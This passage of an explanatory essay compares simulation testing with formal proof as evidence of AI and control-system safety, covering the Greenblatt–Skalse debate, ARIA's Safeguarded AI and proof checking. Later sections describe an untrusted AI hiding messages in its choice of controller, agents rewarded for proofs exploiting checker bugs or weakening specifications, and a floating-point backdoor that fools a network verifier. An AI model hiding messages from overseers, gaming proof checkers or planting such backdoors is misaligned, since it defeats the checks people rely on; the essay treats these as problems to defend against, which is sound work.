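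Current procedures tell pilots to give the system's advice priority over the controller's instructions. Once controllers hear that a pilot is following the advice, they must stop giving that aircraft separation instructions. These rules reduce h by making pilots and controllers behave more as the model assumes, which is sometimes easier than modeling their behavior more accurately.

### Comparing the model with recorded runs

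Simulators have a practical advantage for finding errors in a model because they produce specific predictions that engineers can compare with recordings. During the development of ACAS Xa, the planned replacement for TCAS, engineers flew 279 scripted encounters between real aircraft. Katz and colleagues report that they used the data to correct and validate their simulation tools.

If the engineers had only counted failures, 279 clean encounters would have put an upper limit of about 1 in 93 on the failure probability. But each flight also shows how quickly pilots respond, how the aircraft move and how large the sensor errors are, and engineers can check the simulator against these measurements. A few hundred real runs can therefore improve a model of very rare events, although they can't confirm the probability it estimates. Ordinary airline pilots then flew with the system for nine months,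 which revealed further problems with its alerts and its tracking of other aircraft.

A model that allows many possibilities is harder to compare with reality in this way. The tank model allows any inflow up to 5 litres per second, so a recorded inflow of 3 agrees with it, but so would any other value in that range. Only a value outside the range contradicts the model, and engineers may wait a long time to see one. But a single such value shows that the proof doesn't apply.

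Success rates predicted by learned models of robots sometimes correlate strongly with real ones. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a test of six policies from a public ranking, each in the same 90 real sessions. The model's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. A high correlation helps identify the best policy, but the predictions can still have errors far too large for a safety claim.

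*DreamTrue* (2026) reports such errors for two-armed robot tasks in a standard simulator. The comparison models tended to show failed grasps as successes. A line fitted to their predictions would assign a success rate of about 9 per cent to a policy that never succeeds. The average error in the predicted success rates was 12.9 percentage points, and a better-trained model reduced it to 7.1 points. If h is about 7 per cent and 3 million simulated runs contain no failures, a proof lowers the total bound by only about 0.001 per cent. For models of this quality, improving the predictions would lower the bound far more than adding a proof.

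The comparison also has to include the kind of behaviour that a search will produce. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that had learned from expert demonstrations, using 1,750 sequences of actions and replaying each in a conventional simulator to find the correct outcome. All six models made larger errors when the actions differed from those of the experts. They predicted the robot's hand movements less accurately, and the share of visibly broken videos rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. A developer who compared a model only with recordings of experts would underestimate its errors for a policy that has learned to do something new.

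Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest repairing a model without new recordings by having people watch pairs of imagined runs and choose the more realistic one. They would focus on situations where the model is least certain. People have to judge realism rather than success, because they might otherwise prefer a run in which the agent succeeds by walking through a wall. In tests where a program replaced the human judges, 1,600 such choices raised the share of correct predictions in a maze from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent. The method can remove obvious mistakes, but a search could still exploit the 2.8 per cent of predictions that are wrong, and people are unlikely to notice an error that looks realistic.

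After a search, the best check is therefore to run the chosen design in the real world, under supervision and with protection against serious harm. If 300 such runs resemble normal use and none would have caused harm, the chance of harm per run is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This bound is much weaker than those simulation or proof can give for the model, but it limits p and h together.

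## Choosing between a detailed simulator and a simpler model that can be proved about

The comparisons so far have assumed that a developer can simulate and prove things about the same world model. This is roughly true of software, because the published description of a processor is exact enough for a proof and also determines how a program runs, but it is rarely true of a car in traffic or a robot in a kitchen. A simulator for those can combine tables of measurements, a commercial physics engine and a neural network that predicts what pedestrians do, without anyone having to write down everything the combination allows, as a proof would require.

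Extra detail also adds much more work to a proof than to simulation testing. Suppose a traffic simulator describes each vehicle by four numbers. Going from 10 vehicles to 20 might make each run two to four times slower, without changing the number of runs needed for a statistical bound. If each number can take 100 values, the number of states goes from 10^80 to 10^160. A proof has to cover these states in large groups, and added detail tends to destroy the structure that makes the grouping possible.

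The developer often has a detailed simulator that can only be sampled and a coarse model simple enough for a proof. Whether the proof is useful depends on how the two models are related.

### When a proof carries over

An abstraction is a simpler model that stands in for a detailed one. It is sound if it allows everything that the detailed model allows. To make this exact, let α be a rule that assigns a coarse state α(s) to every detailed state s. The abstraction is sound for a given specification if three conditions hold:

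- If s is a starting state of the detailed model, α(s) is a starting state of the coarse one.
- If the detailed model allows a step from s to s′, the coarse model allows a step from α(s) to α(s′).
- If s violates the specification, so does α(s).

The function α maps each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse model, and applying it to every state in a failing run of the detailed model gives a failing run of the coarse model. So if a proof shows that the coarse model has no failing runs, the detailed model can't have any either.

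The tank model is a coarse model of this kind. It tracks only the water level and the drain, and it allows any inflow from 0 to 5 litres each second. Suppose the plant's engineers also have a simulator with 400 variables, including pump speeds, pipe friction and water temperature. α discards everything except the level and the drain. The abstraction is sound if the simulator's drain works as the coarse model describes and its inflow never exceeds 5 litres in a second. The short proof that the tank never overflows then covers every possible run of the simulator, including those never tested. The engineers still have to derive the 5-litre limit from the simulator's equations, perhaps from the pump's top speed, but they can ignore most of the other variables.

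Unlike a proof, a counterexample in the coarse model may not carry over to the simulator. Suppose the developer wants to raise the level at which the controller must open the drain from 80 litres to 92. In the coarse model, the level can rise from 91.5 litres to 96.5 and then to 101.5 before the drain opens, so the proof fails. But if the simulator's pump slows down after each surge and never adds more than 8 litres over two seconds, the level peaks below 100 and the overflow occurs only in the coarse model. The engineers can add the 8-litre limit to the coarse model and try the proof again. Each repair makes the coarse model more detailed and the next proof somewhat harder.

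A model that allows every behavior is always sound, but nobody can prove anything useful with it. The modeler has to find one that allows everything the real system can do and is still restrictive enough to rule out failures.

### When the simpler model is only an approximation

Engineers usually simplify by approximating instead. Suppose the inflow in the simulator averages 3 litres a second, and a coarse model fixes it at exactly 3. The coarse model may predict the water level well on most days. It also supports a correct proof that waiting until 92 litres to open the drain is safe, because a level below 92 is below 95 one second later and below 98 after two, and then the open drain brings it down. But if the simulator allows two seconds in a row at 5 litres a second, the simulator's tank can overflow. The proof doesn't carry over because the coarse model leaves out runs that the simulator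 allows.

Bak and Tran's proof about the rounded ACAS Xu system doesn't carry over to the original networks, which can give different advice between the rounded points. A sound simplified model would allow, in each cell, any advice that the original network gives anywhere in that cell. Finding that advice requires analysing the network over the whole cell, which the rounding was meant to avoid.

An approximate model becomes sound if someone proves a limit on its error and widens the model to allow any error within that limit. If the inflow never differs from 3 litres by more than 2, a model that allows anything from 1 to 5 litres is sound. The controller that waits until 92 fails certification under this model, which is the right result if two large inflows can occur in a row.

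The detailed simulator can help check whether an abstraction is sound. During each simulated run, a program compares every step with the coarse model, and a single step that the coarse model doesn't allow shows that the abstraction is unsound. Finding no such step is limited evidence, because it covers only the situations that came up. This is still a good use of a simulator, since the whole proof depends on the abstraction being sound, and even a run in which the system doesn't fail can show that it is unsound.

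If nobody can show that the coarse model is sound, the developer has to compare two imperfect results. Suppose 3 million runs are clean in a simulator that misses harm on one real run in 100,000. The bound from the previous section then puts the rate of harm at no more than about 1.1 in 100,000 runs. A proof in a coarse model that misses harm on one run in 1,000 gives a bound of 1 in 1,000, which is about 90 times higher. With those figures the developer should choose the simulator. If the coarse model is sound, the simulator also misses any harm that the coarse model misses, so the proof removes the sampling error without adding any error of its own.

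### Greenblatt's objection and Skalse's replies

Whether good coarse models exist for the harder risks from AI is disputed. In a 2024 discussion under a forum post presenting the guaranteed safe AI paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought it very likely that people could not build an interpretable world model that predicts the world as well as the AI does, even with vast amounts of AI labour. With less confidence, Greenblatt added that proofs about such a model also looked unworkable. The more computation a world model needs, the harder it is to prove anything about it. If a detailed simulation already needs too much computation to run on many inputs, a proof about its predictions is very unlikely to be feasible.

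Greenblatt also doubted that making the model cautious would help much. Suppose an AI writes software, and the specification requires that the software contain no security hole attackers could use. A cautious model that can't tell safe code from dangerous code has to treat all code as dangerous, so nobody could ever run any. Its abstractions are sound but too loose, and tightening them enough to tell the two apart would take nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

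Skalse, one of the paper's authors, replied that the model only has to predict the variables that matter for the specification, within the range of outputs that the AI may produce, so it doesn't have to match the AI at prediction. Similarly, engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting the people who use it. Skalse thought that specifications such as "the AI will never copy itself to an external computer" might need only a modest model.

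Skalse also gave an example of how a vague model can be right where a precise one would be wrong. If someone picks a building on earth at random, any particular floor plan has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof.

Greenblatt answered that the variables that matter for safety may depend on everything else, so predicting them could be as hard as predicting the world. Greenblatt accepted that people can check outputs in particular ways where conventional tools exist, as they do for bridges and some properties of code. The question was whether there are interesting cases where those tools fail and a specially built world model succeeds. Skalse suggested using a detailed model of the human body to prove whether swallowing a chemical is harmful, and thought AI tools might make such a model possible fairly soon. But Skalse also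 said that nobody could reason with such a model at scale even if it existed today, which is close to Greenblatt's point about difficulty.

I think the claim about running time is too strong as a general rule. A program that counts to 10^30 would take longer to run than the age of the universe, yet a two-line proof shows that its counter never goes negative. A proof is hard to find when the program lacks usable structure, and a long running time is only a sign that it may be missing.

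Nobody has yet found that structure for a detailed model of a human body or of all the ways to attack a program, so the objection still holds for the examples that matter most to Greenblatt. The many proofs about compiled software in 2026 bear out Skalse's guess that AI would make proving easier, but they don't settle the dispute, because Greenblatt had already excluded code that conventional tools can check.

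### The chess example

Skalse also considered world models that are themselves neural networks nobody can interpret. Suppose a developer wants to be sure that a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves. The developer could have people try to beat the program and train it on the games it loses, but this gives only a weak guarantee because the players may miss some strategies. Alternatively, the developer could train a second network on the rules of chess, estimate how often it gets them wrong, and then prove that the program can't lose within that number of moves under the learned rules. Learning the rules is much easier than learning to play well, so the second network is easier to trust than the chess program.

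If the opponent has about 30 legal moves on each turn, there are about 30^6, or 729 million, ways to play six moves against a program whose replies are fixed. A proof covers all of these lines, far more than a thousand test games could. A proof that works by trying every line would take about 12 minutes on one processor if the learned rules take a microsecond to evaluate for each line. If they take a second, as a detailed simulation might, it would take about 23 years, so Greenblatt's point about cost applies in full.

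The learned rules may also be wrong. If the network makes no mistakes on 3 million randomly chosen positions, the 3/n rule puts its error rate below one in a million for positions chosen that way. Even at that rate, it could misjudge several hundred of the 729 million final positions, and one of these might be a checkmate that it doesn't recognise. Skalse accepts that such errors will probably remain and that the chess program might exploit them. The developer could also compare the learned rules with each real game and stop the program when they disagree, but this works only if a disagreement appears before the checkmate.

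### How chip makers divide the work

Chip makers use both kinds of model and both methods. They prove that smaller units of a design are correct, often with SAT solvers and other tools that search a circuit's states exhaustively. They then simulate the larger design with both random inputs and tests aimed at awkward cases. This practice came up in the discussion of Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

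A unit that divides double-precision numbers is a good candidate for proof because its two 64-bit inputs have about 3 × 10^38 combinations. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. In 2023, engineers reported a proof that such a unit divides correctly. They split the problem into parts their tools could handle, and the computation took seven and a half hours. They only have to repeat it if the design changes.

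A complete processor has far more states, too many for the same tools to search. Proofs about individual units can also depend on assumptions about how other units behave. For example, the proof for the divider might assume that no new request arrives while it is busy. If another unit sends one anyway, the divider can return a wrong answer even though its proof is correct. Simulating both units together may reveal this error, and a second proof that the other unit always waits would rule it out.

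An engineer can reasonably say that if whole chips still depend on simulation after so much effort, whole AI systems will too. Supporters of proof reply that current tools mostly rely on brute force. They argue that a chip's designers presumably have reasons for believing it works as a whole, and that an AI that is good at mathematics could turn those reasons into a formal proof. This seems plausible for a chip, which people designed from parts with known purposes. The argument is much weaker for a large neural network, because nobody has such reasons for believing that it works.

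### Learned simulators for robots and vehicles

In robotics, the detailed model is increasingly a neural network trained on recordings, and "world model" often has a looser meaning. The University of York, in a 2026 article on safe autonomy, describes a world model as an internal representation that lets a system interpret its surroundings and anticipate how they may change. Such a representation can be very useful for that purpose without specifying which outcomes are impossible.

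Based on the measurements in the previous section, the best of these models can rank policies well enough to decide which ones to test on a real robot, but their errors are too large to support a claim that failures are rare.

Simulators of this kind are hard to prove things about. They output video, so a specification about crushed fingers or dropped cups needs another program to recognise those events, and that program is often a neural network too. The networks are also large, and verification tools have so far worked mainly on small ones.

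Developers can sometimes get a sound abstraction by building a limit into the simulator. If a network predicts the tank's inflow, a line of code can cap every prediction at 5 litres per second. The coarse tank model is then sound for the learned simulator, whatever the network has learned, though the real inflow may still exceed the limit.

Road vehicles offer a similar choice. Testers sample runs from detailed traffic simulators in which other cars behave as recorded drivers do. A much coarser model might only limit the braking of the car ahead to 8 metres per second squared. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, and the car behind starts braking at 6 metres per second squared no more than half a second after the car ahead does. The car ahead needs at least 56.25 metres to stop. The car behind covers at most 15 metres before braking and 75 metres while braking, or 90 in total,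 so a gap of 34 metres is always enough to prevent a collision.

This calculation covers every way the driver ahead might brake within the limit, and it also holds in any simulator that has the same limits and keeps the same two cars in the lane. It doesn't cover a third car cutting into the gap. A traffic simulator based on recorded driving would often produce such cars, but an engineer who relied only on the coarse model might not think of them.

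### What happened at ARIA

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme aimed to build detailed models that could also be used in proofs. In the 2024 plan, AI would help experts build mathematical models of complex systems such as power grids. Dalrymple wrote that teams of people had to be able to audit these models, so the modelling language had to be understandable to humans and suitable for formal methods. The machine-learning part of the programme would then train a controller for a complex system and show, in simulation, that it had verified limits on its failure probability and still performed better than controllers without such limits.

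The first version of the plan, from February 2024, asked for sound bounds from that part. After taking advice, Dalrymple widened this to include estimates that are correct only in the limit, from level 7 on the scale of verifiers, provided that the method included adversarial training. The stated reason was to capture the full range of approaches the programme wanted to explore. The change brought in methods that can handle more detailed models. Adversarial training can make large errors in their estimates less likely, but it doesn't limit the size of those errors.

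In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme before choosing a team for it. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the leading AI models had improved faster than expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, because many of the abilities it would have developed were likely to arrive without it. Dalrymple had come to think it more likely than not that the programme would select no team, and ARIA's management agreed to stop the selection immediately.

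Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives a second reason for the new direction in the restated thesis of May 2026, writing that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient through its open-source tools for AI agents, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure that now communicate over the internet.

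The programme stopped before it could produce evidence on whether sound bounds are possible for learned controllers or whether estimates are good enough, so neither reason is a finding on those questions. But in the area where it now starts, the same exact model can often be both run and used in proofs. There is also older evidence that proofs in this area hold up in practice. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter.

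Physical systems remain a later goal of the programme. Ammann lists power grids, transport and medical devices, and accepts that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible. The suggested alternative is a learned certificate, like those described earlier for control tasks. For climate or epidemic models, the thesis suggests that the aim may have to become showing that a model is consistent rather than correct.

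## Checking the proof and deciding who can rely on it

The developer usually produces the evidence that a system is safe, and somebody else, such as a regulator or a customer, has to decide whether to rely on it. A proof has an advantage here that is separate from how many states it covers. A small program can check a finished proof step by step, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. No such check exists for a simulation report, whose value depends on which scenarios the developer chose, which random seeds they used and whether they left any runs out. (A seed is the number from which a simulator generates all its random choices.)

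### Code that arrives with a proof

The idea comes from work on operating systems. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, described how the core of an operating system could safely run a program from a source it has no reason to trust. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the method in more detail:

1. The host, which will run the program, publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read.
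2. The supplier goes through the program's instructions by fixed rules and derives a formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The supplier proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
4. The host derives the formula again from the program it received, and checks that the proof establishes it.

The host has to trust its own policy and the software that does step 4, but not the supplier. A basic version of Necula's proof checker takes a couple of pages of code. If someone alters the program on its way to the host, the formula normally changes and the old proof fails. If the proof still passes, the altered program also satisfies the policy.

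Necula tried this on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants. Because the proof had already ruled out forbidden memory accesses, the filters could run without safety checks, and they ran ten times faster than filters in a commonly used interpreted language. Necula doubted that proving programs would scale to a realistic size, but AI models have since made this less of an obstacle. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the arrangement to hardware, with processors that run only code that has a valid proof.

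### What an auditor can check

| | Proof | Simulation report |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can check | That the proof establishes the specification for this system | That the listed runs give the listed results |
| A person has to judge | The world model and the specification | The world model, the specification, the choice of scenarios and the program that decides which runs are failures |
| The developer can hide | Failed attempts at a proof, which don't matter | Failed batches of runs, which do |

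Suppose a system fails on average once in 10,000 runs, so a batch of 30,000 runs has a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures. A developer who tries 20 seeds, running one batch for each, has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one batch with no failures, and can then publish that batch with its seed. An auditor who repeats the runs with that seed will also see no failures, and can't tell from this that the developer selected the batch.

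As with a search among designs, the remedy is to use new test cases, so the auditor should choose the seed after the developer has handed over the final system. The auditor then needs another 30,000 runs and access to the system and the simulator.

Repeating a run exactly can also be difficult when the system is a neural network. Computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware and software. *TAO* (2025) notes that exact replay across graphics processors is possible but reduces speed and takes engineering effort. It proposes accepting any result within a set tolerance for each operation, and settling disputes by narrowing them down to a single operation. In a long simulated run, though, a tiny early difference might turn a near miss into a collision. An auditor can avoid the problem by drawing new runs, which don't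 have to match the developer's.

### Evidence for parties that distrust each other

Ammann argues that proofs could help rivals reach agreements, since each side can check a proof without trusting the other. One of her examples is a proof that a computing cluster has used no more than an agreed amount of computation to train a model. The developer might use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ammann thinks evidence from evaluations and attacks by testers is much harder to trust unless the parties also share commercially or strategically sensitive information.

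The argument works best for claims about software. A proof about the cluster's records can't show that the records are complete or that no second cluster exists. Simulation can also meet part of the need. Two rivals could each commit to a secret number and use the sum as the seed, so that neither controls the test cases. They would get only a bound on the failure probability under an agreed distribution, but that may be enough for some agreements.

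An untrusted AI that supplies a controller with a proof can also hide a message in its choice of controller. If 1,024 controllers all meet the specification, that choice can convey 10 bits. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only supply that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

### A checker that accepts false proofs

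Kang and Kim give four conditions for a checked proof to guarantee that the deployed system is safe. The checker must accept only valid proofs, the axioms must be consistent, the specification must express what people mean by safety, and the model must match the deployed system. The proof doesn't establish any of these, and the first three can fail even when the world model is perfect.

Inconsistent axioms are probably the smallest worry. Axioms can prove a false safety claim only if they contradict themselves. If the claim is false, some run violates the specification, and tracing that run step by step proves the opposite of the claim from the same axioms. Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this strength can't prove their own consistency, so it has to be assumed. But all proofs that use the same axioms share this one assumption, which mathematicians have studied for a century.

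Proof checkers have had errors. In 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug in its kernel, the part that accepts or rejects proofs. An OpenAI model had helped find it. A later version fixed three more bugs that OpenAI had found by using AI to attack the checker. Kang and Kim report that an OpenAI agent turned one of these three into two ways of proving a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a dishonest supplier could have used such a bug to "prove" that the flawed valve controller never fails.

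An AI that earns a reward for each accepted proof may learn to exploit errors in the checker. Developers can defend against this by keeping the checker's kernel small enough for people to read, proving the kernel correct, or running every proof through a second, independently written checker. A false proof would then have to exploit an error in both checkers.

### Proofs about exact numbers, programs with rounded ones

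Many neural-network verifiers report only that a network is safe, without a proof that a small checker could verify. An auditor therefore has to trust the whole tool, including its arithmetic.

Verifiers usually treat a network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but computers round, and many verifiers also round in their own calculations. The most common number format for precise work keeps about 16 significant digits. In that format, 10^17 + 1 − 10^17 equals 0 because the computer rounds away the 1 in the first sum, while 10^17 − 10^17 + 1 equals 1.

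Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built this sum into a network as a hidden switch. The network adds the 1 last, so the switch can turn on. They attacked the verifier MIPVerify, whose solvers may add the numbers in a different order, and in its calculation the switch always stayed off. They then used the switch to put a backdoor into a network that reads handwritten digits. When the top left pixel is slightly brighter than usual, the network changes its answer to the next digit. Small changes could therefore cause an error on 100 per cent of images, but MIPVerify reported 4.38 per cent, the same figure as without the backdoor.

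Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence against the backdoor, changing every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value. This didn't affect the network's accuracy. It permanently disabled the backdoor in about half of cases. In a test where the backdoor survived, MIPVerify now detected it on 98.3 per cent of images. The researchers expect other attacks of this kind to get past the defence.

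An attacker can make a verified network fail without tampering with it. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took ordinary trained networks and dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer, then added tiny random changes to try to make the real network err. They tested 32 images from each of two standard sets on five implementations of the network's calculations, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. One implementation, which uses an algorithm that trades accuracy for speed, accounted for 32 of those. Because the images were at the edge of what the verifier accepts, these figures don't show how often a certificate for an ordinary image is wrong.

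Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, has evidence on that, from a certifier that is itself formally verified and calculates exactly. Let m be the lead of the network's chosen answer over the next one, and let L be a limit on how fast this lead can shrink as the image changes. The certifier accepts an image against all changes up to size ε if

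m > L × ε

On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. A search at the usual sizes of 0.14 to 0.3 found none for any test image. Murray then altered the digit-reading network by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect afterwards. With exact numbers, the two steps almost cancel out, but on a real computer they leave large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false.

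Murray's own method adds a rounding allowance to the right-hand side of the formula, large enough to cover every image within ε. It rejects all the certificates that the searches had refuted and still takes only milliseconds per image. On most of the networks, it lowers certified accuracy only slightly. The only other public tool that Murray knows of for networks this size lost most of its certificates on most of the networks when it accounted for rounding in their 32-bit format.

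Jia and Rinard suggest changing the network instead, by restricting its values to coarse steps so that rounding back to the nearest step removes any error. Exhaustive enumeration also avoids the gap if the deployed network does its arithmetic the same way as the tested one. Some tools analyse the program code instead of an idealised network, so they can take rounding into account. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows why this matters with a common function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. It describes such tools' earlier results on neural networks as mixed.

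### Specifications that anything satisfies

Suppose an engineer mistypes the tank's inflow as at least 50 and at most 5 litres per second. No inflow meets both conditions, so no run gets past the starting state, in which the tank is empty. A verifier will correctly prove that the tank in this model never overflows, but it could also prove that the tank stays empty forever.

AI models make the same mistake when they translate ordinary mathematics into a form that a checker can read. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a test in which a model was given the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model's translation made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated statement has no counterexample and can be proved.

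Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, collect several measurements of how common such errors are. Lean could process 89.5 per cent of the graduate-level statements written by one AI agent, but only 60.5 per cent had the intended meaning. In a benchmark on models of real software, leading AI models scored almost 100 per cent for correct syntax but about 46 per cent for agreement with the code. When asked to model a particular program, Claude more or less reproduced the published description of the general algorithm. Its model passed every check but had little to do with that program.

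### Short tests of a finished proof

A few simulated runs can expose many of these mistakes. A simulator built from the mistyped tank model would stop at the first step because it couldn't choose an inflow. Engineers can also give the verifier a system they know is bad, such as a controller that never opens the drain. If the verifier passes it, either the specification or the model is wrong.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend checking whether a model matches a program by running both on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This finds some translation errors with little effort, but it doesn't prove that the model and program always agree. Replaying a counterexample on the real system, as Bak and Tran did, shows whether the reported failure also happens there.

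Random tests would also have exposed the backdoor that MIPVerify missed. The certificate covered changes of up to 0.1 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the backdoor activates when the top left pixel, normally 0, is above 0.05. If a tester changes each pixel by a random amount within the 0.1 limit, the backdoor activates in about a quarter of tests. Ten such tests on one image have a 94 per cent chance of activating it at least once.

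The false certificates that Murray found are much harder to find by chance. They came from a search that used the network's gradients to look for the worst change to each image, and even this search refuted only 24 of 9,549 certificates. Short tests therefore catch gross errors in a proof, but narrow errors require a directed search or a verifier that handles rounding correctly.

### Whether AI has moved the difficulty to specifications

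In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hard steps were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. They wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. By late 2026, AI models could do much of the proving, and debate had shifted to what the proofs were about.

Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that a Claude model had translated one of the company's software kits into formal models. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Some readers concluded that anyone could now verify software by asking an AI to do it. Others replied that nobody knew what such proofs verified. Tolmach and Klaus consider the critics partly right. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that finding bugs this way doesn't establish that the code is correct, and that the main difficulty is now choosing the right model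 and specification.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) thinks people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and name the properties instead. A proof is harder to check than a bug report, which a person can read and confirm, because a proof covers every case and one mistake in the definitions, the model or the checker can invalidate it. Verification used to take so much expert work that peer review and the authors' reputations gave some protection against trivial specifications. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "verified" software by a thousand, far more than those safeguards can handle. He is still very optimistic about formal verification.

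Specifications have always been difficult. According to Tolmach and Klaus, seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, needed years of expert work on its specification before any proof mattered. How much of that difficulty remains today depends on the property being proved. "This program never crashes" means the same for all 123 libraries that Anthropic and Theorem verified, so reviewers can reuse most of their work. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read libsignal's 26,000 trusted lines in just over three weeks of full-time work. Nobody has to read the proof itself, which would take about 16 years at the same rate.

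Tolmach and Klaus also point out that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove. Proof-carrying code prevents this because the host writes the policy and derives the formula itself. Murray divided the work similarly, using AI to help develop the proofs and auditing the definitions, the axioms and the wording of the main theorems. However, the proofs don't cover the code of the certifier that Murray tested, which is a separate program.
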